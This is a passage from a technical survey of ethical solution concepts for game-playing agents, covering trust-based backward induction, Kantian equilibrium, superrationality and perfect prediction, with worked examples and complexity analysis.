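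The last row of the trust-game table has a less attractive result. The target there is (200, 100), and after a gift of $50 neither of player 2's leaves is acceptable, so his duty lapses and he keeps all $150. Two players who follow the procedure never reach this point, because player 1 gives $100. But a person meeting an artificial agent for the first time might well give only $50 to be careful. An agent that strictly followed the final plan would then keep all $150, and she would lose half her money because she didn't trust it enough.

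A simple repair is for the player to fall back on the most recent target that can be met when nothing meets the latest one. After a gift of $50, that target is (150, 50), so player 2 returns $100. Conitzer and colleagues don't say whether each adjustment replaces the earlier ones or adds to them, so their description fits either version. Both versions give the same outcome when both players follow the procedure, because they differ only at points such players never reach. An agent that deals with strangers will reach those points often.

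### Why the loop ends

Neither player's payoff can fall from one round to the next, so later rounds don't undo what earlier ones achieved. It is not obvious, though, that a procedure like this ever stops.

The player who moves just before an acceptable leaf can choose it, so under the first rule she ends up at an acceptable leaf, perhaps a different one. The player who moves before her can then reach an acceptable leaf too, and so on up to the top of the tree. Since the old solution is an acceptable leaf, the new solution must also be acceptable, which means nobody gets less than before.

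So if the payoffs change, someone gains and no one loses. The loop can never return to an earlier outcome, and it has to stop because the tree has a finite number of leaves.

The loop always stops at a Pareto-optimal outcome. Suppose it had stopped while some other leaf was better for one player and no worse for the other. Both players would rank that leaf above the target, one because she gets more money and the other because he gets at least as much and breaks any tie in her favor. The player who moves just before that leaf would not accept the target, and neither would any player who moves earlier. So the solution would have changed, and the loop would have continued.

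The proof needs the tie rule. Suppose the small trust game has no $50 option, so player 1 gives all or nothing. In the second round player 2 returns exactly $100 out of $300, so player 1 ends up with $100 whether she gives her money or keeps it. If she breaks the tie by keeping it, the loop stops at (100, 0), even though she would have just as much at (100, 200).

### What repetition costs

A single round takes as much computation as plain backward induction, so the total depends on the number of rounds. The small trust game needs four passes, counting the first solution and the final check. Some games need far more, such as one in which trust has to build up in stages.

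Two players take turns, and at each turn the mover can stop the game or let it continue. Game theorists call games of this shape centipede games, after the look of the tree. Here is one with six moves:

| Who stops the game | Outcome |
|---|---|
| player 1, at move 1 | (2, 0) |
| player 2, at move 2 | (1, 3) |
| player 1, at move 3 | (4, 2) |
| player 2, at move 4 | (3, 5) |
| player 1, at move 5 | (6, 4) |
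| player 2, at move 6 | (5, 7) |
| nobody | (8, 6) |

At move 6, a selfish player 2 prefers a payoff of 7 to 6 and stops. Player 1 expects this at move 5, prefers a payoff of 6 to 5, and stops first. The same reasoning applies at each earlier move, so the standard solution is (2, 0).

With (2, 0) as the target, player 2 may no longer stop at move 2, because that would leave player 1 with only 1. He may still stop at move 4, where she would get 3. So player 1 stops at move 3, and the solution is (4, 2). With this as the new target, he may no longer stop at move 4 either, and the next solution is (6, 4). One more round gives (8, 6), where nobody stops.

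Each pass gains only two moves. A centipede game of the same pattern with 1,000 moves would need one pass to find the standard solution, 500 passes that each improve on it, and one more to confirm the result. This would take 502,000 decisions, compared with 1,000 for plain backward induction.

Whenever the solution improves, the old solution becomes unacceptable, so each improvement rules out at least one leaf. There can therefore be no more improvements than leaves, and on a tree with *n* nodes the whole loop takes at most about *n*² steps. The ethical motive thus slows the computation but keeps it in polynomial time.

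Much of this work is unnecessary because targets only rise. Once a leaf is unacceptable, it stays unacceptable, so the algorithm can delete it permanently. A faster version starts by sorting the leaves into two lists, one ordered by player 1's payoff and the other by player 2's. Whenever the target rises, the algorithm deletes leaves from the low end of each list. It then reconsiders only the decisions on the path from a deleted leaf up to the top of the tree, because no other decision could have led to that leaf. If a decision on the path comes out the same as before, the algorithm can stop there.

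The result is the same as that of the slow version, because a player with an acceptable leaf within reach never chooses an unacceptable one. But the cost is now easier to control. The algorithm deletes each leaf at most once, and a deletion affects at most *h* decisions, where *h* is the largest number of moves from the top of the tree to a leaf. If every decision point keeps its options in a heap, a data structure that makes the best one quick to find, the total work is at most proportional to

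*n* log *n* + *n* × *h* × log *n*

The first part is for sorting and the second is for updating decisions. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no choices has about a million leaves. On such a tree, the fast version reconsiders at most about 21 million decisions, while the simple loop could in principle make a million passes over a million decisions.

This bound does not help on a long chain such as the centipede, where *h* is about half of *n*. In the centipede, a further shortcut is to remove any decision point that has only one option left. The chain then shrinks from the top as the loop moves down it, and each round touches only a few decisions.

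According to Kumar, Conitzer's team was working on new ethical solution concepts by 2016. They had defined one, outlined a proof that derives it from axioms, and designed a heuristic algorithm that seemed to compute it very well. This concept was presumably different from the trust-based one and harder to compute, because the trust procedure doesn't need a heuristic (a shortcut without a guarantee).

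### Who gets the gain

Each test in the trust procedure compares a player's payoff with the same player's payoff in the previous solution, so the procedure never compares one person's welfare with another's. If a designer expressed player 2's payoffs in cents, or replaced them with rankings from worst to best, the procedure would choose the same leaf. Altruism, aversion to inequality and limited trust all need a common scale for the players' payoffs, and it is hard to see where a designer would get one for a hospital patient and a delivery company.

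However, the procedure doesn't distinguish large sacrifices from small ones. Suppose player 1 can either stop at (2, 0) or let player 2 choose between (0, 5,000,000) and (3, 1). If she lets him choose, he has to pick (3, 1) and give up almost five million so that she doesn't lose 2. If his options are instead (0, 5) and (3,000, −0.01), he has no duty to choose the second, and she goes without 3,000 because it would leave him a hundredth of a unit worse off than if she had stopped. Most people would want an agent to make the opposite choice in both cases.

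To divide the gain in the small trust game, the procedure picks (200, 100) over (100, 200). Player 1 doubles her money, and player 2 has to return two-thirds of what he holds, a far larger share than the average second mover returned in Johnson and Mislin's pooled experiments.

Player 1's advantage comes from the option to give $50, not from moving first. Without that option, as already shown, player 2 returns $100 and the game ends at (100, 200), provided that player 1 breaks her tie in his favor. The option therefore moves $100 from player 2 to player 1, even though nobody uses it in the end.

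The step size matters just as much. If player 1 can again give $50, but player 2 returns money in multiples of $50, then in the second round he returns exactly what she gave. A gift of $50 leads to (100, 100), and a gift of $100 leads to (100, 200). Player 1 gets $100 whatever she does, so under the tie rule she gives everything, and the loop stops at (100, 200).

If player 2 can return any amount, then whenever player 1 gives *x*, he returns *x* and keeps 2*x*. She ends up where she started and he gets the entire gain from her trust, so she has no self-interested reason to trust him. The result of (200, 100) depends on player 2 sometimes having to return too much because he can't return the exact amount. Each time this happens and player 1 profits, the target goes up.

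A weakness, at least in the reconstruction, is that a designer who draws the same situation on a slightly different tree gets a different division of the money for no ethical reason. The rule protects player 1 against loss but does not determine how to share a profit. A designer could require every round to leave player 1 strictly better off, but would then have to decide by how much.

### Starting from the selfish solution

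The procedure takes its first target from backward induction, and a different first target could lead to a different final outcome. In the small trust game, if the first target is one of the four Pareto-optimal outcomes, the procedure stays there, even at (0, 300), where player 2 takes everything. Starting at (50, 150) leads to (100, 200), and only (100, 0) and (150, 50) lead to (200, 100).

A good argument for starting from the selfish solution is that it is what the players can expect if neither trusts the other, so it measures what a trusting player puts at risk. Duties of trust would make little sense if they started from an outcome that already assumed trust.

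But the selfish solution can be unjust. Suppose player 1 can either leave player 2 alone, which gives (2, 2), or threaten him. If she threatens him, he can either hand over some money, which gives (3, 1), or fight, which gives (0, 0). He would rather hand over the money than fight, so by backward induction she threatens him, and the first solution is (3, 1). No other leaf gives her 3, so the loop stops immediately and returns this robbery as the "ethical" solution. Player 1 hasn't betrayed player 2's trust, because he never trusted her.

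Conitzer and colleagues suggest that solution concepts of this kind might capture what a player deserves, insofar as this depends on her earlier moves. The robbery counts against this suggestion, at least for the reconstructed rule, because the rule makes each player's first payoff a minimum for everything that follows, however she obtained it. The researchers do call for further concepts to capture other ethical concerns, and extortion would be a natural candidate.

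A designer would have little basis for choosing between such concepts. Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, observes that moral reasoning still has no broadly accepted mathematical framework. An argument from axioms, like the one his team outlined for its later concept, would help because people could judge a few general principles instead of a series of odd examples.

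### A third player and hidden moves

The 2008 concept covers only two players with perfect information, and Conitzer and colleagues name both restrictions as openings for further work.

When a game has a third player, someone has to decide whose losses can cancel a duty. Suppose player 1 can stop at (2, 0, 5) or continue, in which case player 2 chooses between (0, 5, 5) and (3, 1, 4). The third number is the payoff of a bystander who never moves. A selfish player 2 would choose (0, 5, 5), so player 1 stops, and the target is (2, 0, 5). The most direct extension of the rule accepts a leaf only if all three players get at least their target payoffs. This excludes (3, 1, 4) because the bystander loses 1, so player 2 no longer has a duty to player 1, even though the bystander risked nothing. If the rule ignores the bystander instead, two players who trust each other can gain at everyone else's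 expense.

Neither version is right in general. A loss of 1 to a bystander should perhaps not cancel the duty, but the loss of a house should. To distinguish these cases, the procedure would have to compare welfare between people, and its main attraction is that it avoids such comparisons.

If some moves are hidden, player 1 may take a risk without realizing it, and the experiment by Gillies and Rigdon indicates that people treat such a partner differently. Player 2 may also be unable to tell whether player 1 took a risk. Simple backward induction then no longer works, because player 2 can't choose separately at points in the game that look the same to him.

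### Letting past treatment settle only ties

*On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* (Megiddo, 2023) makes a much more cautious proposal, which leaves the players as selfish as before. It assumes that a player always chooses the outcome with the higher payoff, and that his payoffs already reflect any compassion he feels. How others have treated him affects his choice only when two or more options tie for his highest payoff.

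Megiddo's example is a game he calls Indifference. Player 1 first decides whether player 2 gets 1 or 0. Player 2 then decides whether player 1 gets 1 or 0. Neither can affect their own payoff directly. Megiddo calls a choice friendly if it is the best for the other player among the options that are best for oneself. Player 2 has four strategies:

| Player 2 is friendly | If player 1 is friendly | If player 1 is unfriendly |
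|---|---|---|
| only if player 1 was (Tit-for-Tat) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| only if player 1 was not | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| always | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| never | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Player 2's payoff depends only on the column player 1 chooses, so once she has moved, all four of his strategies are worth the same to him. Nash equilibrium rules out only two of the eight cells. Player 2's choice among the strategies still matters because it changes player 1's incentives. If he is always friendly, she gets 1 whatever she does, so she has no reason to be friendly. If he plays Tit-for-Tat, she gets 1 by being friendly and 0 otherwise. A rational player 1 is then friendly, and player 2 is certain to get 1 rather than 0.

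Theorists often remove ties by changing the payoffs very slightly, but Megiddo argues that this doesn't work here. Suppose player 2's payoffs change by a thousandth in favor of the unfriendly option. Player 1 now gets 0 whatever she does, so she has no reason to be friendly, and player 2 may lose a whole unit because of a preference worth a thousandth.

This rule requires a change to backward induction, because a choice may now depend on moves higher up the tree. Megiddo suggests preparing a tentative choice for each scenario, so a decision point would hold one choice in case the other player counts as friendly and another in case she doesn't. The algorithm would later select the one that applies. In a longer version of the game, player 2 first chooses between two subgames. If he goes on to play Tit-for-Tat, they are worth (2, 1) and (1, 1), so he gets 1 either way. If this were part of a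 larger game, he could base his choice on how player 1 had treated him before. She might threaten to be unfriendly unless he picks the subgame that gives her 2, but the threat isn't credible, because she would lose a unit by carrying it out. Megiddo works through such examples but gives no general algorithm or running time.

His rule changes nothing in the small trust game. Every dollar player 2 returns costs him a dollar, so he never faces a tie, and the solution remains (100, 0). The rule applies only to ties, so it can't produce trust when repaying that trust costs the player money. Megiddo had already come much closer to the trust procedure in reports from 2003 and 2010, where he argued that preferences may change during play, so that one player comes to want the other to do well or badly, depending on what the other has done.

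The two ideas fit together at one point. When player 2 can return any amount, the trust procedure has him return exactly what player 1 gave, so she is indifferent between trusting him and keeping her money. The third rule of the reconstruction is simply that she is generous. Megiddo's version of Tit-for-Tat for repeated play opens with a friendly move, before anyone has done anything to deserve it. If player 1 follows the same principle here, she gives the full $100.

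## Solutions for players who assume that others reason as they do

The trust procedure makes player 2's duties depend on what player 1 risked. Players can also cooperate without looking at each other's past moves, when each asks what would happen if everyone reasoned as she does. Most solution concepts based on this question are for games in which players move at the same time, but one is for game trees.

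### The same action for everyone

The economist John Roemer introduced Kantian equilibrium in 2010. Its simplest form applies to symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and face the same payoffs. Each player chooses the action that would be best for her if everyone took it. In a Nash equilibrium, a player instead assumes that the others will keep their actions the same when she changes hers.

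In Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so a Kantian player cooperates. A lone defector would get 6, but a Kantian player ignores that outcome because the players act differently in it. *Peer-to-Peer Network* (2023) uses the same reasoning to counter free riding in networks whose members share resources.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had reached the same conclusion in 1983 from an assumption about logic. He argued that if sound reasoning leads one player to an answer, it must lead an equally rational player in the same position to the same answer. Both players then know they will act alike, so they only have to choose between both cooperating and both defecting. Hofstadter called this superrationality. Istrate (2021), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, points out that Hofstadter's idea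 and Roemer's lead to the same definition in simple symmetric games, although Hofstadter's is about rationality and Roemer's is about morality. He adds that the link to Immanuel Kant is loose, as Roemer recognizes. Kant asked people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow, whereas Roemer's players ask which common action gives them the highest payoff.

*Superrational types* (2018) proves that every symmetric game has a superrational solution, but its examples leave open whether this is better than a Nash equilibrium. Nor does acting alike always mean cooperating. Suppose a lone defector gets 10 instead of 6, and the players may leave their choices to chance. If both cooperate with probability *p*, each gets on average

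4*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 8*p* − 5*p*²

Each player's expected payoff is largest when both cooperate with probability *p* = 0.8. Each then gets 4.2, slightly more than the 4 they would get if both always cooperated. Two Kantian players would therefore each defect one time in five.

In Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma, the players have to mix. Each of *n* people may send her name to a referee, and a person wins a prize only if hers is the only name. Nobody wins if everyone sends a name or if no one does, so both definite common actions are worthless. If everyone sends her name with probability *p*, each player wins with probability

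*p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

because she has to send her name while the other *n* − 1 players hold back. The slope of this expression has the same sign as 1 − *np*, so her chance rises until *p* reaches 1/*n* and falls after that. With 20 players, each should enter with probability 1/20. Someone then wins about 38 percent of the time, and each player's own chance is about 1.9 percent.

### Finding the best common mix

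An algorithm can easily find the best single action by comparing one outcome per action. Finding the best common mix is much harder. Istrate proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether some common mix gives each player at least a given payoff, even with two players and payoffs of only 0 and 1.

His proof turns the clique problem, which is NP-hard, into a game. A clique is a set of points in a network in which a line joins every pair, and the problem is to decide whether a network contains a clique of *k* points. In the game, two players each name a point. Both get 1 if a line joins their points and 0 otherwise, including when they name the same point. If both choose at random from a clique of *k* points, they get 0 only when they choose the same one, so their average payoff is 1 − 1/*k*. This is 2/3 for a clique of three and 3/4 for a clique of four.

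A theorem by Motzkin and Straus (1965) implies that no common mix has a higher average payoff than this formula gives for the largest clique. To see why, suppose a mix includes two points with no line between them. They never score against each other, so moving probability from one to the other changes the average payoff at a constant rate. In at least one direction the payoff doesn't fall, so probability can be moved that way until one of the points is dropped. Repeating this step leaves a clique. Within a clique the players fail only when they match, and equal probabilities make matches as rare as possible. A common mix worth 1 − 1/*k* therefore exists exactly when the network has a clique of *k* points, so a fast algorithm for finding good common mixes would also find cliques fast.

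The difficulty disappears in symmetric coordination games, where players get nothing unless they all choose the same action. In these games, some single action is always at least as good as any mix. But several actions may be equally good, which creates a different problem. In one of Istrate's examples, two actions are equally good if both players choose the same one, but if they choose differently, they get 1 and 2, the worst payoffs in the game.

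Suppose *k* players have *r* equally good Kantian actions, and each picks one at random. The probability that they all pick the same one is

*r* × (1/*r*)ᵏ = 1/*r*ᵏ⁻¹

Suppose *k* players choose independently among *r* Kantian actions, each with equal probability. If any mismatch leaves them with almost nothing, they do worse than under perfect coordination by a factor of nearly *r*ᵏ⁻¹. For example, four friends choosing among ten equally good restaurants without communicating would all meet one time in a thousand. Istrate shows that this is the worst case for players who share the same random mix of Kantian actions, provided that no outcome of the game beats every common action. Equal probabilities make a full match least likely.

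A shared random signal, as in correlated equilibrium, solves this problem and lets the players follow the same procedure while taking different actions. In the Platonia Dilemma with 20 players, each can announce a random number from 1 to 20. They add up the numbers and divide by 20, and the remainder determines who sends her name. Someone always wins, and each player's chance rises from 1.9 to 5 percent.

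The gain is even larger in a game where two players choose between C and S. Both get 10 if they both choose C, and 6 if they both choose S. If they choose differently, the one who chose S gets 200 and the other gets 100. Each player gets at most 10 if both must take the same action, and at most about 79 on average if they randomize independently with the same probabilities. If a shared coin toss decides who plays S, each gets 150 on average. Istrate therefore lets Kantian players share a program instead of an action, building on program equilibrium, in which programs can read each other's code. But his definition depends on exactly what counts as the same program, applies only to some games in which everyone has the same options, and can allow infinitely many solutions.

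### Players in different roles

The trust game is not symmetric, since one player gives money and the other returns it, so it is unclear what it would mean for both to do the same thing. Roemer's more general definition, multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, applies when each player's action is an amount. In such an equilibrium, no player would want everyone's amount multiplied by the same factor. According to *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026), these equilibria are always Pareto-optimal.

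Take the version of the trust game in which both players start with $10, player 1 sends *x*, and player 2 returns *y*. Ignore the order of moves for now. If both amounts are multiplied by *s*, the payoffs are

player 1: 10 + *s*(*y* − *x*)

player 2: 10 + *s*(3*x* − *y*)

When *y* is between *x* and 3*x*, scaling up both amounts hurts neither player and helps at least one, so the players scale up until player 1 sends all $10. Any repayment from $10 to $30 is then an equilibrium. Sending and returning nothing also fits the definition, because zero times any factor is zero, so the claim about Pareto optimality holds only for amounts above zero.

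Now suppose we describe player 2's choice as the fraction of the tripled money that he returns. Halving both choices cuts the repayment to a quarter, because he returns half the fraction of half the money. Player 2 would want to scale both choices down if he were returning more than half, and player 1 would want to scale them down to nothing if she were getting back less than a third. Only repayments from $10 to $15 remain. The players and their options are the same as before, but the new description removes three-quarters of the range.

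*The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* examines how much of the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes Kantian players can reach if someone chooses a suitable description of the game. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) adds the concern that the equilibrium depends on the status quo. A designer who can choose the description has considerable influence over who gets the money, and the definition of the equilibrium gives no rule for using that influence.

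The way options are labeled can cause a similar problem. Suppose two friends can each go to a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. Their payoffs are (2, 3) if both choose Bach and (3, 2) if both choose Stravinsky. Roemer relabels the options so that the friends also count as doing the same thing when each goes to her own favorite. They then go to different concerts and get 1 each, although both would be better off going to either concert together. Istrate finds this unintuitive and would have them toss a coin to decide which concert to attend together.

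A designer could also make the trust game symmetric by having both players adopt the same plan for both roles, then drawing lots to assign the roles. Each player then gets half the total on average. In the small trust game, that is $150 if the plan has player 1 give everything, no matter how much player 2 returns. A Kantian player who cares only about her average payoff therefore has a reason to give money as player 1 but no reason to return any as player 2.

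### Rawls, Bentham and aspirations

Istrate concludes that a Kantian equilibrium that is both general and practical may not exist, and offers several simpler rules instead. Each selects a lottery over the Pareto-optimal outcomes.

Istrate's Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, maximizes the average payoff of the worst-off player. The Bentham-Harsányi rule, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham and the economist John Harsanyi, maximizes the total. Istrate compares them using a couple choosing between two concerts. The partners get payoffs of (6, 1) at one, (3, 2) at the other, and nothing if they go separately. The Rawlsian rule picks (3, 2) because the worse-off partner gets 2 instead of 1, while the Bentham-Harsányi rule picks (6, 1) because the total is 7 instead of 5.

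The aspiration rule depends only on whether each player is happy with an outcome, meaning that it gives her at least her median payoff among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. The rule selects a lottery that minimizes the largest probability that any player is unhappy. Suppose the Pareto-optimal outcomes are (10, 1), (9, 2), (8, 3) and (4, 7). The median payoffs are 8.5 and 2.5, so player 1 is happy with the first two outcomes and player 2 with the last two. No lottery can make each player happy more than half the time, and choosing among the four outcomes with equal probability makes each happy half the time.

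All of these rules are easy to compute. Istrate (2020), in the longer version of the same paper, writes out the calculations as linear programs, which are optimization problems whose goal and constraints contain only sums of variables with fixed weights. For the Rawlsian rule, the variables are the probabilities of the outcomes and a number *z*. The program makes *z* as large as possible, subject to

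average payoff of each player ≥ *z*

sum of the probabilities = 1

with no probability below zero. A second program keeps this value of *z* and makes the total payoff as large as possible, which ensures that the solution wastes nothing. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because a shared lottery assigns probabilities directly to outcomes. When players mix independently, the probability of an outcome is a product of their separate probabilities, and these products are what make the Kantian problem hard.

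### From tables to trees

These definitions are for games written as tables, with a row for each strategy of player 1 and a column for each strategy of player 2. A tree can be converted into such a table, but the table may be far larger than the tree. The small trust game has seven leaves and a table of 3 × 8 = 24 cells. If player 1 could choose among 20 gifts and player 2 could either repay or not after each one, the tree would have 40 leaves, but player 2 would have 2²⁰ strategies and the table would have about 21 million cells. An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the size of the table can therefore take exponential time in the size of the tree.

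The algorithm can apply the Rawlsian and Bentham-Harsányi rules to the list of leaves instead of the table, because every cell leads to some leaf and different cells often contain the same outcome. The linear programs then need only one probability for each Pareto-optimal leaf.

In the small trust game, those leaves are (0, 300), (100, 200), (200, 100) and (300, 0). The Bentham-Harsányi rule ranks them equally because each totals $300. It requires player 1 to give everything but doesn't specify how much player 2 should return. Without lotteries, the Rawlsian rule has a tie between (100, 200) and (200, 100), since the poorer player gets $100 in both. With lotteries, it gives each player an average of $150. Player 2 could achieve this by tossing a coin to decide whether to return $100 or $200.

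But a coin toss between (0, 300) and (300, 0) also gives each player $150 on average, so the Rawlsian rule accepts it too, even though one player is sure to get nothing. The aspiration rule has the same defect here, because both medians are $150 and each player is happy half the time under either coin toss. A designer who dislikes this could apply the Rawlsian rule to the players' actual payoffs, but would then need another way to break the tie between $100 and $200.

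These rules also disregard how the players reached a leaf, so they treat a gain that one player owes to the other the same as a windfall. The Bentham-Harsányi and Rawlsian rules require a common scale for the players' payoffs. The trust procedure doesn't, and neither does the aspiration rule, since each player compares outcomes only with her own median. But none of these rules starts from the selfish solution, as the trust procedure does, so their solutions don't have to give a player what she can get by threats. In the robbery game from the previous section, the Rawlsian rule picks (2, 2), where player 1 leaves player 2 alone, while the trust procedure stays at (3, 1).

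### Solving a tree for players with foresight

In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) designed a solution concept specifically for game trees, and they regard it as the counterpart of superrationality for sequential games. The players assume that everyone correctly predicts the whole course of the game, and would also have predicted it correctly if it had gone differently.

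Newcomb's problem shows what this assumption changes. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. A very reliable predictor put the million there only if he foresaw that you would take only the closed box. Some people take both boxes, because the money is already there or not, and taking both adds $1,000 either way. Others take only the closed box, because they think if they took both, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the closed box empty. Fourny and colleagues regard both choices as rational under different assumptions and work out what the second kind of reasoning implies for games.

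The simplest example has the shape of a trust game. Peter can stop at (0, 0) or trust Mary, who then chooses between (1, 1) and (−1, 2). Suppose the game were going to end at (−1, 2). Peter would foresee this and stop, because he prefers 0 to −1, so the game would not end there. Both players can therefore rule that outcome out. This leaves Mary with only (1, 1), which gives Peter a good reason to trust her. In the standard solution, Peter stops at (0, 0) because Mary would choose (−1, 2) if he trusted her.

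The general method starts with the player who moves at the top of the tree. It eliminates an outcome if she has another branch in which every remaining outcome is better for her, because she would foresee the worse outcome and take the other branch. The method repeats this step until only one branch has any outcomes left, then moves down that branch to the next player.

It requires that no player be indifferent between two outcomes, so the ties in the small trust game have to be broken. Player 1 gets $100 at both (100, 0) and (100, 200). Suppose she prefers the second, where player 2 has more. The eliminations at the top of the tree are then:

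| Player 1's alternative | The least it can now give her | Outcomes it eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| give $0 | $100 | (50, 150) and (0, 300) |
| give $50 | $150 | (100, 0) and (100, 200) |
| give $100 | $200 | (150, 50) |

Giving $50 is worth at least $150 in the second row because the first row already removed (50, 150). Only (200, 100) and (300, 0) remain at the end. Player 1 gives everything, player 2 prefers $100 to nothing, and the game ends at (200, 100). The trust procedure gives the same result. If player 1 breaks her tie the other way, (100, 200) disappears one row earlier, but the result is the same. Player 2 gets nothing at both (100, 0) and (300, 0), but he never has to choose between them.

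Fourny and colleagues prove that this method always leaves exactly one outcome. The mover's best remaining outcome can never be eliminated, so at least one outcome always survives. If outcomes survived in two branches, the one worst for the mover could still be eliminated by the other branch, so all survivors must lie in a single branch.

The result is also Pareto-optimal. At each step, the mover prefers every outcome that survives to every outcome that drops out. Every outcome except the final one drops out at some step, so at least one player prefers the final outcome to it.

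Two algorithms compute these solutions. The general one traces every elimination and takes time proportional to at most *n*³ × *h*, where *n* is the number of nodes and *h* the depth of the tree. The quick one finds the branch with the mover's highest payoff and the best payoff she could get in any other branch, then deletes every outcome that pays her less than the second figure. In the small trust game, her highest payoff is $300, after a gift of $100, and the best she could get elsewhere is $150. Deleting the outcomes that pay her less than $150 leaves the same two outcomes as the table does.

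The quick algorithm takes time at most proportional to *n* × *h*. On the tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no choices, *n* × *h* is about 42 million, while *n*³ × *h* is about 2 × 10²⁰. In the six-move centipede game, the quick algorithm reaches (8, 6) in one pass from the top, while the trust procedure needs several rounds.

### Foresight without fairness

The players in this model are selfish, and they cooperate only because they expect others to foresee any betrayal. The result matches that of the trust procedure in the small trust game, but it can be very different in other games.

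The trust procedure guarantees player 1 at least what she would have had in the previous solution. Perfect prediction guarantees her at least the most she could get in any other branch, even if player 2 would never give it to her there. Suppose both players choose whole-dollar amounts. If player 1 gave $99 and player 2 returned all $297, she would have $298. After a gift of $100, player 2 must therefore leave her with at least $298. If she breaks the tie between the two gifts in his favor, the game ends at (298, 2), whereas the trust procedure ends at (100, 200).

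This also makes the concept a poor description of what people do, although Fourny and colleagues present it partly as an account of real exchanges and promise keeping. If player 1 starts with $10 and both players use whole dollars, the concept predicts that player 2 will return $28 out of $30. Real second movers return a far smaller share on average.

Player 2 can even end up worse off than if player 1 had not trusted him. In the earlier example, where player 1 can stop at (2, 0) or let player 2 choose between (0, 5) and (3, −1), the trust procedure releases player 2 from his duty. But perfect prediction rules out (0, 5), because player 1 would have stopped, leaving player 2 with (3, −1).

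Fourny and colleagues checked all 18 games with strict preferences in which one player either stops the game or lets the other choose between two options. Perfect prediction gives the same result as the standard solution in 15 of them. In two of the other three, it leaves the second player worse off.

A designer would also have a problem if a partner didn't play as the method predicts. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) explains that the solution assigns decisions only along the path that the players actually take. If a cautious person gives an agent $50, the solution doesn't specify what the agent should do next. The agent could solve the rest of the game as a new game, but only its own decision is left, so it would keep all $150.

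### Magical thinking

Critics object that a player's choice does not cause others to make the same choice. Istrate cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who sees Kantian reasoning as a form of magical thinking because players act as if they could influence what is outside their control. The economist Robert Frank calls this "voodoo causation". In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better for a player whatever the other one does, even if the player wishes for a common choice.

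Istrate replies that he is describing how people reason, not how they should. He points to experiments by Levine and colleagues (2020) in which people often judged an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. This is a fair defense of the concept as psychology, but a designer deciding how an agent should act needs a different defense.

*Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) explains superrationality without assuming that players believe they influence each other. Superrational players expect to make the same choice because their reasoning is identical, just as two unconnected calculators give the same answer to the same problem. This answers the objection that superrationality relies on magical influence, but only for players whose reasoning really is identical. A player who merely resembles her partner has weaker grounds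 for expecting the same choice.

Fourny and colleagues similarly distinguish causing an event from being evidence about it. Player 2 cannot change the gift he has already received, but he may believe that if he were going to keep the money, player 1 would have predicted this and given nothing. The players need only believe that prediction is perfect. If both believe it, they play accordingly and their predictions come true.

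However, player 2 gains by giving up this belief once he has the money, and player 1 has to rely on him not to. People also have plenty of evidence against the belief. In the original trust experiment, many second movers returned almost nothing, which their partners had evidently not foreseen. Fourny and colleagues suggest that ordinary selfish players could use the solution as the basis for a contract. That would work, but the contract would then bind player 2 to repay whether or not he believed in the prediction.

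Istrate also objects that this kind of reasoning is too demanding. He is criticizing a later version for games written as tables, which Fourny presented in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017). It requires players to know that everyone is rational in all possible worlds, which is stronger than ordinary common knowledge of rationality. Istrate cites an experiment by Beard and Beil (1994) in which people did not reliably carry out even two rounds of a simpler kind of elimination. Even the small trust game requires three rounds. This objection matters less for software, which can easily run the quick algorithm, but it is a good reason not to expect human partners to follow the same argument.

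Istrate also claims that the table version selects (10, 10) in the game where one player should choose C and the other S, although both players would prefer (100, 200) or (200, 100). This conflicts with *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), which states that the table version has at most one solution and that any solution is Pareto-optimal. Istrate describes the method as repeatedly eliminating outcomes that are not individually rational, meaning those that give a player less than she could guarantee herself. Each player can guarantee herself 10, which eliminates (6, 6). Each can then guarantee herself 200 by choosing S, but no outcome gives both players 200, so on this reading none survives. This fits the 2019 paper's statement that some games have no solution. The better objection is therefore that the table version sometimes gives no answer.

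A player can also be partly Kantian. Alger and Weibull (2013) give a player a degree of morality *m* between 0 and 1 and have her maximize

(1 − *m*) × own payoff + *m* × the payoff if everyone acted as she does

Under this formula, a player in the prisoner's dilemma with Istrate's payoffs cooperates whenever *m* is above one-half. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 if the other's choice is fixed, and cooperating raises it by 1 if both make the same choice. Istrate is therefore wrong to criticize the formula on the grounds that such a player defects unless *m* is exactly 1.

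Istrate instead proposes a player who takes the Kantian action unless another action's payoff is more than a certain multiple of what each player would get if everyone took the Kantian action. In the same game, a multiple above 1.5 is enough for cooperation, because a lone defector gets 3 instead of 2. But adding the same amount to every payoff changes this threshold. If the amount were 100, the threshold would fall to 103/102, and even a very greedy player would cooperate.

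## Choosing the most ethical equilibrium when information is hidden

The trust procedure and perfect prediction both depend on a player returning money that he could keep. A more cautious approach assumes every player is selfish. Many games have several equilibria, so a designer can have the agents play the one that scores best on an ethical objective. Because it is an equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone.

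The objective may be the sum of the payoffs, the payoff of the worst-off player, or the product of the players' gains over some starting point. The Rawlsian and Bentham-Harsányi rules use two of these objectives, but they choose among all Pareto-optimal outcomes, whether or not selfish players would stick to them. Suppose two firms each adopt standard A, B or C, and both get nothing if they choose differently:

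| Both adopt | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Worst-off firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 12) | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| B | (4, 8) | 12 | 32 | 4 |
| C | (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | 5 |

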